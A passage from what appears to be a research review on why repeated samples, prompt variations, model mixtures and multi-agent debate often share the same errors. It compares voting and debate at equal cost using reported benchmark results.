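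Althoubi's main experiment uses the first of these designs. It cannot show whether training causes repeated errors, because both modes use weights from the same training. Tan and colleagues suggest two possible causes, common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later supervised training, but leave the controlled experiments to others.

### Reinforcement learning and loss of variety

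The best evidence about training concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the model's final answers, and training makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B before and after this training. Both models had already learned to imitate solutions written by stronger models.

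The researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from a range of models. They divided the solutions into steps and grouped steps with the same meaning to find points where a solution could continue in different ways. At each point, they used entropy to measure how evenly a model divided its probability between two continuations. Entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90–10 split.

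Entropy was lower after reinforcement learning at nearly every point the researchers tested. It fell even between steps with different mathematical content, so the effect was not just a preference for certain wording. In new samples, the trained models also produced fewer distinct continuations. The same training improved some skills, including recovery from distracting steps in math problems.

These results show that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of ways a model reaches correct answers. They are only indirect evidence about repeated errors, because the researchers removed every solution with a wrong final answer. A model might reason in fewer ways and still give many different wrong answers, or reach the same wrong answer in many ways.

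Comparisons of coverage, meaning how many questions a model solves at least once in many attempts, suggest something similar. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which base models, which have not had this later training, had higher coverage than their trained versions. Saha and colleagues note that Yuan and colleagues (2026) do not accept lower coverage as evidence that reasoning has become less diverse.

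*Reasoning with Sampling* also found that sampling from a base model in a way that favours its likely outputs could match the single-answer accuracy of reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the base model's distribution, making likely outputs more likely. Sharpening alone can raise the collision index without changing which answer wins the vote. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.4, and the correct answer and another wrong answer with probability 0.3 each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives about 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19. The chance that two wrong samples match rises from 0.51 to 0.63, but a large vote returns the same wrong answer before and after, so the voting ceiling does not fall.

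Training can also change which answer is most likely. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with rewards for correct answers and once with rewards for matching the majority of its own 16 samples, even when that majority was wrong. After the second kind of training, wrong majorities on problems outside the training set became correct about three times as often as they would have through resampling alone.

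This can happen because each training step combines many problems. A problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so the other problems largely determined the direction of the change. The first step included 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong, and the researchers estimate that the step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

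The method depends on the wrong rewards pointing in different directions. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues could reverse up to 30% of the correct rewards at random without changing the overall direction of training. Reversing the same proportion by a common rule based on response length changed the direction badly. They therefore expect the method to fail when a misconception affects many problems in the same way. Training with correct answers eventually produced better majority votes.

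Reinforcement learning can therefore both concentrate a model's answers and correct some of its wrong majority answers. Neither Saha and colleagues nor Wilson and colleagues report how often wrong samples give the same answer before and after training. A direct test would calculate the collision index for both versions of the model on questions that both often get wrong.

### Answer options and wrong keys

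Some repeated errors may come from the multiple-choice format. If a model tends to choose a certain letter regardless of the answer it labels, all of its copies will share that bias. To check for this, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 GPQA Diamond questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time.

The same answer text won the vote in all three orders of the options on only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, although it was correct on a quarter of the questions in the original order. Much of the agreement within one order therefore depends on the position of the options.

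The mini model's vote accuracy also fell from 50% in the original order to 29% in the random orders, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. A bias against D would not by itself explain a fall, because the correct answer was equally common at each letter in the original order. The falls may be due to chance, or the models may have seen some of the questions in their original order during training.

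Althoubi argues that position bias cannot explain the effect of the reasoning mode, because the weights and the order of the options stayed the same. This does not rule out position bias, since the same weights could have a stronger bias in one mode than in the other. The mathematics tests are better evidence against that explanation, because they have no options and the collision index still rose.

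*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that on 28% of GPQA Diamond questions, every student who sampled GPT-4.1 got high agreement and accuracy of 30% or less. Because this happened for every student, bad luck in sampling is an unlikely cause, and the errors do not depend on one exact prompt. The model may have lacked the knowledge or been misled by a tempting wrong option, or the answer key may have been wrong, and the result does not distinguish between these causes. According to the paper, a few questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that the models consistently answered against the key.

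Wrong answer keys could also affect Althoubi's main result. If a key is wrong, a model that reasons well may give the true answer in every sample, and the grader will count this as a repeated error. With reasoning off, the same model may make several different mistakes, which gives a lower collision index. Restricting the comparison to questions marked wrong in both modes does not remove this problem. The same problem would arise if the grading program failed to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form.

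For the 8B model on MATH-500, the restricted comparison had only 21 questions and an average increase of 0.084. Two questions with wrong answer keys, on which the index went from 0 to 1, would produce that increase. On GPQA Diamond, with 94 questions and an increase of 0.129, it would take about 12 such questions. Wrong keys are therefore a less likely explanation there, but only a fresh check of the keys could rule them out.

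## Tests of whether varied prompts or mixed models help

Copies of one model may repeat a wrong answer because of something particular to that model, or because the question misleads most language models. A vote among different models could avoid the first kind of error but not the second. Users can also try smaller changes with one model, such as raising the temperature or giving each copy a different prompt.

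### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it never changes how tokens rank by probability at any single step. If a model produces its answer in one step, a wrong answer that is the most likely at a low temperature is still the most likely at a high one, though by a smaller margin.

When an answer takes several steps, raising the temperature can change which final answer is most likely, sometimes for the worse. Suppose a problem has two steps, a model gets each right with probability 0.8 at temperature 1, and a mistake at either step leads to the same wrong answer. The correct answer then has probability 0.64 and wins a vote over many samples. At temperature 2, the model gets each step right with probability 0.67, so the correct answer has probability 0.44 and loses to the wrong answer, which has probability 0.56.

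Coverage can still rise because of other questions. Suppose that on a second question with two options, the model picks the correct one with probability 0.01 at temperature 1 and about 0.09 at temperature 2. The chance that twenty samples include the correct answer then rises from 18% to 85%. Average coverage over the two questions rises from 59% to 93%, but a large vote now gets both questions wrong instead of just one.

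Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, raised the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on a set of programming problems. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts generally increased, but this gain in coverage does not show that voting would become more accurate.

### Different prompts

A large vote that draws equally from several prompts tends to select the answer with the highest average probability across those prompts. This helps when each prompt leads to a different mistake. Suppose that under each of three prompts the correct answer has probability 0.4 and a wrong answer has probability 0.5, but the wrong answer is different for each prompt. A large vote under any one prompt would select its wrong answer. In the combined vote, the correct answer wins because it still averages 0.4, while each of those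 wrong answers averages about 0.17.

The tests of GPT-4.1 with reordered options showed that some shared errors depend on the prompt. Voting across several option orders would reduce the effect of a preference for one letter.

Varied prompts can turn a correct vote into a wrong one, even when they make it more likely that at least one sample is correct. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40 under the original prompt and its nearest rival has 0.35. A user replaces this prompt with two others. The correct answer and the rival have probabilities 0.75 and 0.10 under the first new prompt, and 0 and 0.70 under the second. Two samples from each new prompt include the correct answer about 94% of the time, compared with 87% for four samples from the original prompt. But averaged over the two new prompts, the correct answer has probability 0.375 and the rival has 0.40, so a large vote returns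 the rival.

Wang and colleagues found higher coverage without a reliable gain in voting. They had four language models suggest ideas for solving each problem, and added a different idea to GPT-4o-mini's prompt each time. Coverage after 100 attempts, in percent, was as follows:

| Test | Same prompt | Varied ideas |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.0 | 79.0 |
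| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9 | 95.1 |

Sampling from a single prompt produced a narrow range of answers on MMLU-Pro. Each question has at most ten options, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one, but on more than a fifth of the questions GPT-4o-mini never gave it. Varied ideas reduced that share, though the varied prompts did not consistently improve on the original prompt in majority votes on MATH.

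Coverage was highest when the added text contained ideas that addressed the problem directly. Adding ideas about baking recipes did not help, nor did repeating the question word for word.

### Role prompts and similar wording

Another common approach assigns each copy a role. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) told three copies of Qwen2.5-14B to act as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Each copy wrote a short rationale for 100 GSM8K problems at temperature 0.7. A separate program, an encoder, turned each rationale into a list of 768 numbers meant to represent its meaning. The average cosine similarity between the lists was 0.888, on a scale where 1 means two lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

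Patel concludes that the roles changed the phrasing but left the copies with largely duplicate evidence, equivalent to about two independent chains of reasoning. This estimate is based on the effective rank, a measure of how many different directions the three lists cover, which averaged 2.17 out of 3. The effective rank is not an effective number of votes, which would be only about 1.08 for three votes if 0.888 were the error correlation ρ. Neither 2.17 nor 0.888 measures how often the copies made the same mistake.

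Similar wording is weak evidence of shared errors because two solutions to one problem mention the same names, numbers and operations even when only one is correct. In the cyclist problem, a solution that subtracts the last 15 miles and one that doesn't could be worded almost identically but give 25 and 40. Two rationales can also differ greatly in wording and reach the same wrong answer. Patel acknowledges that the encoder's scores partly reflect a shared topic rather than shared reasoning. A different encoder gave an average similarity of 0.908 on 50 of the problems. The rationales were also limited to 128 tokens, so some may have ended before the step that decided the answer.

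Patel also tried a vote that gave more weight to copies whose rationales differed more from the others. When the copies could not read one another's work, this scored 84%, and a plain vote among five samples scored 86%. When they could read parts of the other rationales, the weighted vote scored 87% and the plain vote 84% in one run, but both scored 85% in the next. With 100 problems, these differences are too small to show which method is better.

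A larger study tested whether models whose answers are similar in meaning also make the same errors, though it compared different models instead of copies of one model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much each pair's answers differed in meaning. They then measured how often the same pairs gave identical wrong answers on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most distant, so similarity of meaning barely helped predict shared errors.

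A measure based on file compression did better. If compressing two texts together saves a lot of space, they share patterns of characters. After an adjustment for how often each character appears, the rate of shared errors was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Counting identical wrong answers is still the more direct test of whether role prompts help.

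### Shared wrong answers across models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made such a count for pairs of different models, using published answers from two leaderboards. For every pair, they took the questions that both models got wrong and calculated how often the two wrong answers matched:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected by chance |
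|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance rates assume that each model picks at random among the wrong options. The chance rate is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance rate.

After adjusting for other factors, models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies a match rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

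Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from their accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each correct 70% of the time on four-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

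Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, was higher among more accurate models on both tests. The trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions, which suggests later training contributes to it. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers do not think question difficulty explains the trend.

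Both studies used answers from the same HuggingFace leaderboard, so they are not fully independent. Both also calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option on a question is much more plausible than the rest, models with nothing in common would still often choose it. The reported excess over chance therefore reflects both shared training and misleading options.

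*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) shows how strongly a model can favor one answer option. GPT-4o answered nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each without seeing the passage. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. On one of those three, it still strongly preferred that answer when Bradley removed the question and left only the list of answers.

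Bradley also found faulty answer keys in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those cases the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. As with repeated answers from one model, faulty keys could make accurate models look more alike in their errors than they are. They are unlikely to explain most of the shared errors, since even the pair of models with the fewest had 994 in common.

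### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A vote among all 15 was correct on 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. They conclude that voting does not help because the models fail on the same questions.

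The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, which averaged 74.6%. It fell short of Gemini because the other 14 votes came from weaker models. If all 15 models had been 74.6% accurate, the same result would have been a gain of almost ten points over any single model.

The gain was not larger because the models' errors were correlated. If each model had kept its own accuracy but made errors independently, a majority of the 15 would have been correct about 98% of the time. The vote fell below Gemini because some members were weaker and their errors were also correlated. Weaker members with independent errors would not have scored below Gemini, nor would 15 correlated models as accurate as Gemini, unless voting had made them worse. A vote among only the four strongest models, which averaged 87.2%, would measure the effect of correlation more clearly because it would remove most of the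 difference in accuracy.

The 98.4% coverage also does not support the paper's claim that the models collectively know the answer, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the correct one 98.7% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also report that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but they don't give the rate expected by chance. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it would be high even if errors were random. That share is always 100% when only one model fails, and it averages 67% when two models pick at random among three wrong options.

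### Correlations among 28 models

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* compares repeated samples from one model with votes from different models. Twenty-eight models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items in four tasks: checking facts, checking math solutions, reviewing code and spotting popular misconceptions. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7.

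The researchers estimated γ, the correlation between the hidden scores in the Gaussian copula model. For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, so a vote among three samples reduced the average loss, a measure of the harm from errors, by only 0.001. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, γ averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not.

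The errors of different models were therefore less correlated, but far from independent. Under the Gaussian copula, a very large vote among models that are each 80% accurate would have an error rate of about 14% if γ is 0.59, and 18% if it is 0.84. These rates are extrapolations from an assumed distribution of difficulty. The estimates of γ also leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their correlations could not be calculated.

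Whether two models came from the same family had no clear effect on items that deserved rejection. After adjustment for ability and task, the 95% interval for the estimated effect included zero. On medical questions, however, Turkmen and colleagues estimated γ at 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 between them. The benefit of choosing models from different developers may therefore depend on the task, and measuring how often two models fail together is a better guide than knowing who developed them.

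Groups with correlated errors can still make better decisions by changing how many approvals they require. If approving a bad item is especially harmful, for example, a group of seven might require five approvals instead of four. In the 28-model study, choosing this number according to the harm from each kind of mistake, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a majority vote. Taking correlation into account as well brought the reduction to about 16%. This approach shifts the group's mistakes towards the less harmful kind, but it does not make the models' errors less correlated.

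### Mixtures compared with one strong model

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) popularized the case for mixing models. The paper's system arranges several models in layers, and each model receives all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, while GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

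That comparison does not hold compute equal, since the mixture runs many models and GPT-4 Omni answers alone. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge. Goel and colleagues found that such judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after they controlled for accuracy. A higher score from a judge is therefore weaker evidence than more correct answers on a test with a reliable answer key.

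*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested Self-MoA, which replaces the different models in a mixture with repeated samples from one strong model. Self-MoA outperformed mixtures on many popular tests, particularly when the mixed models varied in quality. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between variety and quality, since adding different models can lower the average quality of the answers. It also identifies cases where a mixture may still be better, so it does not rule out mixing models of similar strength.

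Turkmen and colleagues found results more favourable to mixtures. They turned exam questions into yes-or-no questions and compared ways of choosing a group of models for a fixed number of calls. On medical questions, choosing the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI in the setting the researchers describe, gave an error rate of 17.0%. A second method, which took into account how much new information each model added, chose two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, and gave an error rate of 16.3%. With four models on general exam questions, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%, respectively.

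Both methods made the same number of calls, although the price of a call differs between models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of about 16.9% on the medical questions, and adding four other models lowered it by only around 0.6 percentage points.

A complete test at equal cost would also include five samples from GPT-5-chat. The 28-model study suggests that repeated samples would add little on yes-or-no questions. If so, the mixed group would keep its small advantage. That advantage also required labelled data, because Turkmen and colleagues used the answers to 80% of the questions to choose the models and to learn the most likely correct answer for each pattern of votes. A user without an answer key could not do this.

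### When weaker voters help

One weaker voter cannot outvote two copies of a strong model that always agree, but two weaker voters can outvote a single copy, though only when both disagree with it. On questions with two possible answers, a majority vote among these three is more accurate than the strong model alone if the weaker voters are right more often than the strong model when they both disagree with it.

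For independent errors, this gives a simple condition. If the strong model has accuracy a and the two weaker voters each have accuracy b, the vote improves when

b/(1 − b) > √(a/(1 − a))

A strong model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. If errors are independent, adding two equally accurate weaker voters helps only when each has odds better than 3 to 1, or accuracy above 75%. Two voters with 80% accuracy raise the accuracy of the majority vote to 92.8%, while two with 70% lower it to 86.8%.

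By the same calculation, the minimum for GPT-5-chat, which was 83.1% accurate on the medical questions, is about 69%. The Alibaba and Moonshot models in the better group were 77.4% and 76.3% accurate. Turkmen and colleagues also tried a method that gave more weight to choosing models unlike those already in the group. The second and third models selected this way were only about 66% and 67% accurate, and the method's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. The minimum is only a rough guide here because their rule for combining answers was not a plain majority, but these voters would have been too weak even if their errors had been independent.

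Shared errors raise the accuracy that weaker models need before adding their votes improves on a strong model alone. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and votes with two independent models that are each right 80% of the time. Both weaker models are right on 64% of the strong model's errors, which adds 6.4 points, and both are wrong on 4% of the questions it gets right, which loses 3.6 points. If shared errors reduced the 64% to 30%, the vote would gain only 3 points, less than the 3.6 it loses, and would be less accurate than the strong model alone.

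## Debate compared with voting at equal cost

Three copies that each give an opening answer and then debate for three rounds make twelve calls to the model. If the debate scores higher than a single answer, or than a vote among the three opening answers, the extra calls alone could explain the gain. A fairer comparison is with a vote over about twelve samples, or one that uses as many tokens as the debate.

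These two standards differ because a debating copy reads the other answers before it revises its own. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens, every answer takes 300, and each revision prompt contains the question and all three latest answers. The vote and the debate then each produce 12 answers, or 3,600 tokens. With the tokens read included, the vote processes 4,800 tokens and the debate processes 12,900, which is enough for a vote over about 32 samples. Many providers charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so a vote at equal price would often have between 12 and 32 samples.

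### Equal numbers of answers

In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' experiment with the same version of GPT-3.5 and the same prompt, but gave the vote as many answers as the debate instead of only three. They also used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set instead of 100. One answer alone was correct 76.7% of the time. The other results, in percent, were as follows:

| Answers | Vote | Debate |
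|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate appears to do slightly better than a three-answer vote, but it scores 5.2 points below a nine-answer vote, far more than chance would explain with this many problems. The second round of debate added nothing, while three more votes added 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is another way to find the answer that several samples agree on, with the model combining the samples instead of a vote count.

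That result comes from one old model and one test. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the same kind of comparison on 23 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters. Three copies gave opening answers and revised them twice, and the rival was a vote over nine samples from the same model. Each test had 100 questions. Average accuracy in percent was:

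| Test | One copy | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly improved on a single copy except in arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. It tied with the vote on three tests and lost to it on CommonsenseQA. The two methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote and took 1.6 times as long. Ferreira and colleagues cite *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) among earlier work in which debate between copies of one model often failed to beat a vote with the same budget.

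Ferreira and colleagues' first measurements made debate look worse than it was. Some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn, and the growing transcript filled the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. The copies then returned empty answers, which the grading program marked wrong. When the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window, debate's deficit relative to voting in one set of comparisons fell from 1.84 points to 0.06. Other studies that report losses for debate may contain the same error if nobody checked for empty answers.

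### Five copies on seven tests

Alongside their martingale theorem, Choi and colleagues reported experiments with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B. The seven tests were arithmetic, GSM8K, the professional medicine and formal logic sections of MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA, and predicting which of two replies people preferred. They tried three kinds of debate. In the first, each copy read every other copy's answer; in the second, each read only some of the others' answers; and in the third, a central copy combined all the answers. Each kind ran for two, three or five rounds, which made nine versions of debate for each model.

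The table shows average accuracy in percent, using the best of the nine debates for each model. The columns that exclude arithmetic are recalculated from the published scores.

| | Qwen, all seven | Qwen, without arithmetic | Llama, all seven | Llama, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Best debate | 73.8 | 73.4 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| Vote | 76.9 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 69.7 |

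For Qwen, the vote's advantage comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate scored 76%. Problems extracting final answers may have lowered that debate score. On the other six tests, the two methods are nearly equal. The paper gives two scores for this debate on formal logic, and using the lower one makes its six-test average 72.9%, slightly below the vote's. For Llama, the vote stays about 2.3 points ahead without arithmetic.

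The comparison favours debate in two ways. The vote used only the five opening answers, while a two-round debate in which every copy revises takes 15 calls. The debate result is also the best of nine, picked after the scores were known, and some of the nine will have scored well by luck. Only nine of the 18 debates had a higher average than a single copy, and all six with a central copy had a lower one, although the paper's text describes debate as consistently better.

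Qwen's best debate beat the vote on CommonsenseQA, by 85.7% to 83.0%. Llama's best debate lost to the vote on the same test, and so did debate on average across the 23 models that Ferreira and colleagues tried. Qwen's result is therefore weak evidence that debate suits this kind of question.

Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two of the tasks. The vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and 86.7% on HellaSwag, and the best debates scored 94.0% and 86.7%. A single copy scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the program failed to read many of the larger model's answers, so the apparent gain of more than 18 points from either method may mostly reflect how the answers were formatted.

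### More rounds or more copies

A user with a fixed number of calls can use them for more copies or more rounds. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the best debates for both models had two rounds, the fewest tested. When every Qwen copy read all the others, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of adding discussion rounds and adding copies of a Llama 3 model on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. When three copies discussed each question for one to ten rounds before voting, a straight line fitted to accuracy sloped slightly downward, although accuracy jumped between nine and ten rounds. With three rounds and one to ten copies, the line sloped slightly upward. Kaesberg and colleagues report that accuracy falls with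 more rounds and rises with more copies, but the slopes are small and come from a single test.

The copies also had different expert roles, and the study did not include a vote over an equal number of independent samples. It compared two ways of ending a discussion, by a vote or by continuing until enough copies agree, so its results in favour of voting do not show that voting beats debate. The study does support independent opening answers, because accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when every copy drafted a solution before reading the others'.

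### Equal limits on tokens

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* gave each method the same limit of 960 written tokens per question. One copy could use them all in a single answer, a vote divided them among three samples, and a debate divided them among seven calls, six by two debaters and one by a moderator who gave the verdict. The tests were MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts from a text, and GSM8K. Accuracy in percent was:

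| Test and model | One answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1-8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3-8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1-8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3-8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate beat the vote in two of the four cases, but neither is good evidence for debate. With Ministral on GSM8K, both methods did much worse than a single answer. The researchers suspect that a temperature of 0.7 was too high for this model's arithmetic, since some of its samples contained nonsensical sums or no readable answer.

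With Llama on MuSiQue, debate was correct on 47 questions that the vote got wrong, and wrong on 37 that the vote got right. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three. Of the 960 tokens allowed, the median debate used 518 and the median vote used 26. That is about nine tokens per sample in the vote, enough for an answer but not for any reasoning. The experiment may therefore have compared answers given after written reasoning with answers given without it. At the prices the researchers paid, one debate cost as much as about seven samples.

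Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, used a stricter limit that covers reading as well as writing. Each copy has a window of W tokens for everything in one call. If the question takes q tokens, each of the other n − 1 copies' messages takes m, and fixed instructions take c, then the room left for reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

If the context window holds 1,200 tokens, the question takes 100 and each message takes 200, a voting copy has 1,100 tokens left for reasoning, ignoring the instructions. A copy in a five-way debate also has to read the other four copies' messages, which leaves it only 300. With a 6,000-token window, the two copies have 5,900 and 5,100 tokens left, so the difference matters little for a problem that needs 500.

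Nguyen and colleagues write a copy's accuracy as p × φ(g), where p is its accuracy with unlimited room and φ(g) is the fraction of that accuracy it reaches with g tokens. Reading the other answers may raise p by some amount Δp, but it also reduces g. Debate can beat a vote among the same number of copies only if

Δp × φ(g_debate) > p × (φ(g_vote) − φ(g_debate))

For example, if p is 0.80 and reading the other answers lowers φ from 0.95 to 0.90, it must also raise p by more than 0.044 to compensate. The researchers measured Δp directly in four combinations of model and test and found that it was small and sometimes negative.

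The comparison of debate and voting covered 980 combinations of model, test, window and number of copies. The five models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of the combinations. Voting was significantly better in 57%, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the rest showed no clear difference. With a 1,200-token window, voting led by 42 points on average, or by 13.7 points excluding cases where reading used up almost all of the window. The gap fell below one point at 6,000 tokens.

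Most of the 93% therefore reflects cases where reading left too little room for reasoning. When there is ample room, debate and voting tie, as in Ferreira and colleagues' corrected figures. The debates in those ties also made more calls than the votes because they included a round of revision.

### A formula for effective team size

The experiments above compare particular group sizes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a general formula for how much each added copy contributes. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard as the group grows. The formula is the one for the effective number of votes, except that the correlation can fall as the number of copies n rises, according to ρ = c × n^(−β):

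effective size = n / (1 + c(n − 1)n^(−β))

If β is 0, the effective size levels off at 1/c, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call a hard ceiling. If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to n.

In their main results, however, effective size measures the variety of the answers. Thirty copies have an effective size of 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and 1 if they all give the same answer, whether it is right or wrong.

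The researchers fitted the formula to groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B under four conditions. The copies answered independently, debated, reread only their own previous answers (self-correction), or read answers to unrelated questions as a placebo. The table gives c and β. MMLU-Hard contains 724 questions from difficult MMLU subjects, and GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

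| Test | Independent | Debate | Self-correction | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.93, 0 | 0.85, 0 | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.65, 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.86, 0 | 0.81, 0 | 0.78, 0.01 | 0.53, 0 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.43, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.27 |

Debate made the answers much more alike on GSM-Hard, where 30 debating copies had a fitted effective size of about 1.8, compared with 4.7 for independent answers and 5.8 for self-correction. On the two multiple-choice tests, independent answers had so little variety that debate could not reduce it further, and the fitted ceiling is slightly higher for debate.

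Less variety need not mean less accuracy. The placebo produced the most variety on every test, although unrelated answers should not add useful evidence. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether copies were right or wrong together, rather than whether they gave the same answer, all the conditions on GSM-Hard had a hard ceiling. Much of the extra variety without debate must therefore have been among wrong answers, though these are still easier to outvote when they differ from one another.

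Accuracy hardly depended on whether the copies read one another's work. Debate and self-correction were equivalent to within 5 points on all three tests. On GSM-Hard, a single answer was right about 10% of the time, and accuracy rose by 16.4 points with debate and 18.2 with self-correction. This suggests that answering again produced most of the gain. The prompt may have exaggerated the gain, because it asked for the final answer before the reasoning, which would lower accuracy in the first round. The main comparison is also with self-correction, not with a vote over the same number of independent answers.

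A single longer answer can also outperform debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Qwen scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with one careful answer of 619 tokens and 60.7% with a debate that used 17,401 tokens.

### Cases in which debate scored higher

A few results favour debate among copies of one model. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, a two-round debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote on their opening answers. That gap is about five questions, and the debate used more model calls. On GSM8K, debates with assigned roles scored lower than the vote.

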